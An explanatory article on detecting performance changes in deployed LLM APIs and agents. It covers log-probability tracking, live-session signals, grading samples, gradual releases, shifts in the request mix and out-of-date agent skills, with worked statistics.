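Some trackers look for any change in a model, whether or not its answers have become worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists changes a provider can make behind the same interface, including further training, compression and a new system prompt. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers requested a single token at a time from 189 live services and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. These requests are cheap enough to repeat every hour.

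The paper reports 37 suspected changes in 29 of the services over more than four months. Thirty-four of the changes affected models with publicly available weights, which several companies may host in different ways. Two providers would not discuss the suspected changes, and one of these said it made changes regularly. The paper concludes that undisclosed changes are pervasive, but it found none in about 85% of the services. The method requires the provider to reveal token probabilities, and it does not show whether a change makes an agent better or worse.

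In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and initially reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime", so the results showed a change in the model's default answer rather than a loss of ability.

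The same study found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing had fallen from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. A product that ran the output directly could have stopped working even if the code itself had not got worse. A company therefore needs to test the model together with the software that uses its output.

Broader daily tests can show which abilities have changed. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) runs 11 small sets of everyday tasks and records accuracy, cost and response time. More sets cover more kinds of use, but each result adds another chance of a false alarm.

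### What live sessions can reveal

A popular agent handles far more real tasks than anyone could afford to run as tests. But a company seldom records whether each task truly succeeded. The user may not check the answer, or a mistake may come to light only weeks later. Companies therefore rely on indirect signals:

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| User corrections | Mistakes that users notice, including kinds that no test covers | Convincing mistakes, and users who leave without commenting |
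| Abandoned sessions | Long waits or an agent that is stuck | Whether the user gave up or already had the answer |
| Tool errors | Outages, expired logins and changed commands | Old or incomplete data in the correct format |
| Cost, tokens and number of steps | Loops, lost context and changed effort settings | Wrong answers that take the usual amount of work |

These signals can reveal changes quickly when there are many users. Suppose users correct the agent in 20% of sessions, and a fault raises this to 22%. If sessions are independent, detecting the rise with 80% power takes about 6,500 sessions from before the fault and another 6,500 from after it. A service with 10,000 sessions a day collects 6,500 in less than a day. Several sessions by the same person provide less information than the same number by different people.

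Complaints need checking against other evidence. Willison notes that claims of falling model quality often turn out to be unfounded, although the August 2025 decline was real. Complaints may rise after a news report or a price increase, and they may fall simply because dissatisfied users have left.

Pandey proposes ways to find tool faults that produce no error message. The monitoring software would classify each tool reply as successful, partial or failed, so that a rise in partial replies could trigger an alarm even if every request technically worked. It would also compare delays with the quality of later decisions. In many companies different teams monitor these two signals, so nobody may notice when they get worse together.

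In one test, partial replies rose from 4% to 22% while accuracy fell only from 87% to 86%. The proposed system flagged the problem at that point, when a team watching only accuracy would have had little reason to react. But Pandey generated the data to imitate the fault, so the test does not show how often the method would work or raise false alarms in a real service.

In another of Pandey's cases, a service decided whether a user may open a file or other resource. Its decision on the same request differed depending on whether the request came from a web page or directly from another program. Each version looked acceptable on its own. A company can find such faults by sending the same request in both forms and comparing the decisions. It does not need to know the correct decision in advance, but the test cannot detect a fault that makes both decisions wrong.

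### Grading a sample of real work

A company can measure success more directly by having people grade a random sample of sessions. At a success rate of 75%, a sample of 100 has a margin of error of about 8.5 points. A sample of that size will probably miss a fault that affects one session in a thousand. The sample has to include sessions without complaints, or it will overstate the failure rate and miss problems that users did not notice.

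A language model can grade many more sessions, but its mistakes can hide part of a decline. Suppose it accepts 95% of good results and wrongly accepts 20% of bad ones. If the agent's true success rate falls from 75% to 65%, the measured rate changes from

0.95 × 75% + 0.20 × 25% = 76.25%

to

0.95 × 65% + 0.20 × 35% = 68.75%

so a 10-point fall looks like 7.5 points. The grader can drift too. If an update made it accept 30% of bad results instead of 20%, the measured success rate of the unchanged agent would rise from 76.25% to 78.75%. To detect this, the company can keep a set of sessions that people have already graded and have the model grade them again after each update.

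Human and model graders may both lack the information they need to judge an agent's work. For example, a grader who sees only a conversation about a refund cannot confirm that the customer received the money. Checking the payment records is slower but measures the result the customer cares about.

### Gradual releases and changing requests

Giving a new version to a random group of users makes it easier to tell a worse agent from harder requests. These users and those on the old version bring a similar mix of work at the same time, so a difference between the two groups probably comes from the new version. Suppose 5% of the 10,000 daily sessions use the new version, and users normally correct the agent in 20% of sessions. The margin of error for the difference in correction rates is about 3.6 points after one day and 1.4 points after a week, again assuming independent sessions.

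A gradual release limits the damage from a bad update, but it may end before a slow fault appears. It also cannot detect a change by the model provider that reaches users with and without the update at once. If the provider offers fixed model versions, the company can keep a small group of users on the old one for comparison. Otherwise it has to compare current results with past ones, and users may have been asking for different things then.

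To check for that, the company can sort requests into types and compare their shares over time. One common measure is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share/old share)

It is zero if the mix has not changed. Suppose bug fixes fall from 75% to 50% of requests and new features rise from 25% to 50%. The index is then

(0.50 − 0.75) × ln(0.50/0.75) + (0.50 − 0.25) × ln(0.50/0.25) = 0.27

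A common rule of thumb treats values above 0.25 as a large change. As with OpenAI's research tasks, a new mix of tasks can change the overall success rate even if the agent does equally well on each type as before. If an agent completes 80% of bug fixes and 40% of feature requests, its overall rate falls from 70% to 60% when bug fixes drop from three quarters of its tasks to half. Recalculating the new results with the old shares would give 70% again.

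The index does not measure how well the agent handles the new mix, and it does not detect changes within each type of request. If users start reporting bugs in fewer words, for instance, bug fixes may become harder while remaining 75% of requests. Grading a sample from each type can reveal this as a lower success rate for bug fixes.

### A simulated fall from 87% to 51%

Rath (2026) warns in *Agent Drift* that agents working together may get worse as their shared history grows, even if nobody changes them. An agent that assigns work might begin to favour one agent over others, or a financial assistant might gradually give less attention to risk. The paper reports a task success rate of 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifting ones.

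These figures come from 847 simulated workflows. Rath chose how the simulated agents would behave, so the fall is a projection, not a measurement of deployed agents. The reported benefits of three remedies, including showing agents examples of their early work, come from the same simulation.

The proposed index combines 12 measures, such as which tools the agents use, how long their answers are and how often people step in. It signals drift when it falls below 0.75 in three successive windows of 50 interactions. A company could adopt the individual measures as warning signs, but no evidence from real use supports the threshold or the weights. Some changes may be harmless, such as a new order of tool calls that produces the same result.

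### Instructions that go out of date

There is better evidence for drift in an agent's surroundings. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for one kind of task, such as publishing a program. It may name commands, web addresses and software versions that later change. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) documents 107 real changes of this kind that affected 22 skills. They came from public sources such as PyPI (Python packages), npm (JavaScript packages), GitHub Actions (software automation) and Docker Hub (ready-made software environments).

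Many software changes do not affect a skill. An outdated version number is harmless if it appears only in a comment, but it may break an installation command. Fan and colleagues tested a simple program that checked addresses and versions without considering how the skill used them, and it had a false-positive rate of 40%.

The researchers' own system, SkillGuard, uses a language model to identify which details a skill depends on, then checks only those. It gave no false alarms in 599 control cases. It found 76% of known changes with the best of five models, but only 24% with the worst. In a separate check of 49 real skills, 22 had at least one confirmed change. SkillGuard flagged 12 of these and missed ten. It also flagged two skills incorrectly according to labels fixed in advance, but the researchers later decided that these were real changes too.

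The 22 skills would not necessarily make an agent fail. One of the changes confirmed later was that a documentation page had moved, but its old address redirected to the new one, so an agent could probably still read it. Fan and colleagues measured whether instructions were out of date, not whether agents completed fewer tasks as a result. SWE-bench would not measure such a drop either, because it installs old versions of the software for each task.

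Running each skill regularly in a complete test environment would be more thorough, but someone has to build and maintain that environment. Checking the instructions directly can also make repairs easier. When a model was told only that a skill was out of date, it repaired 2 of 20 skills. When it was also told which detail had failed, it repaired 25 of 32. With a short, plain description of the change, it repaired 12 of 20, which was not significantly worse than when it was told the failed detail, and much better than with only a general warning.
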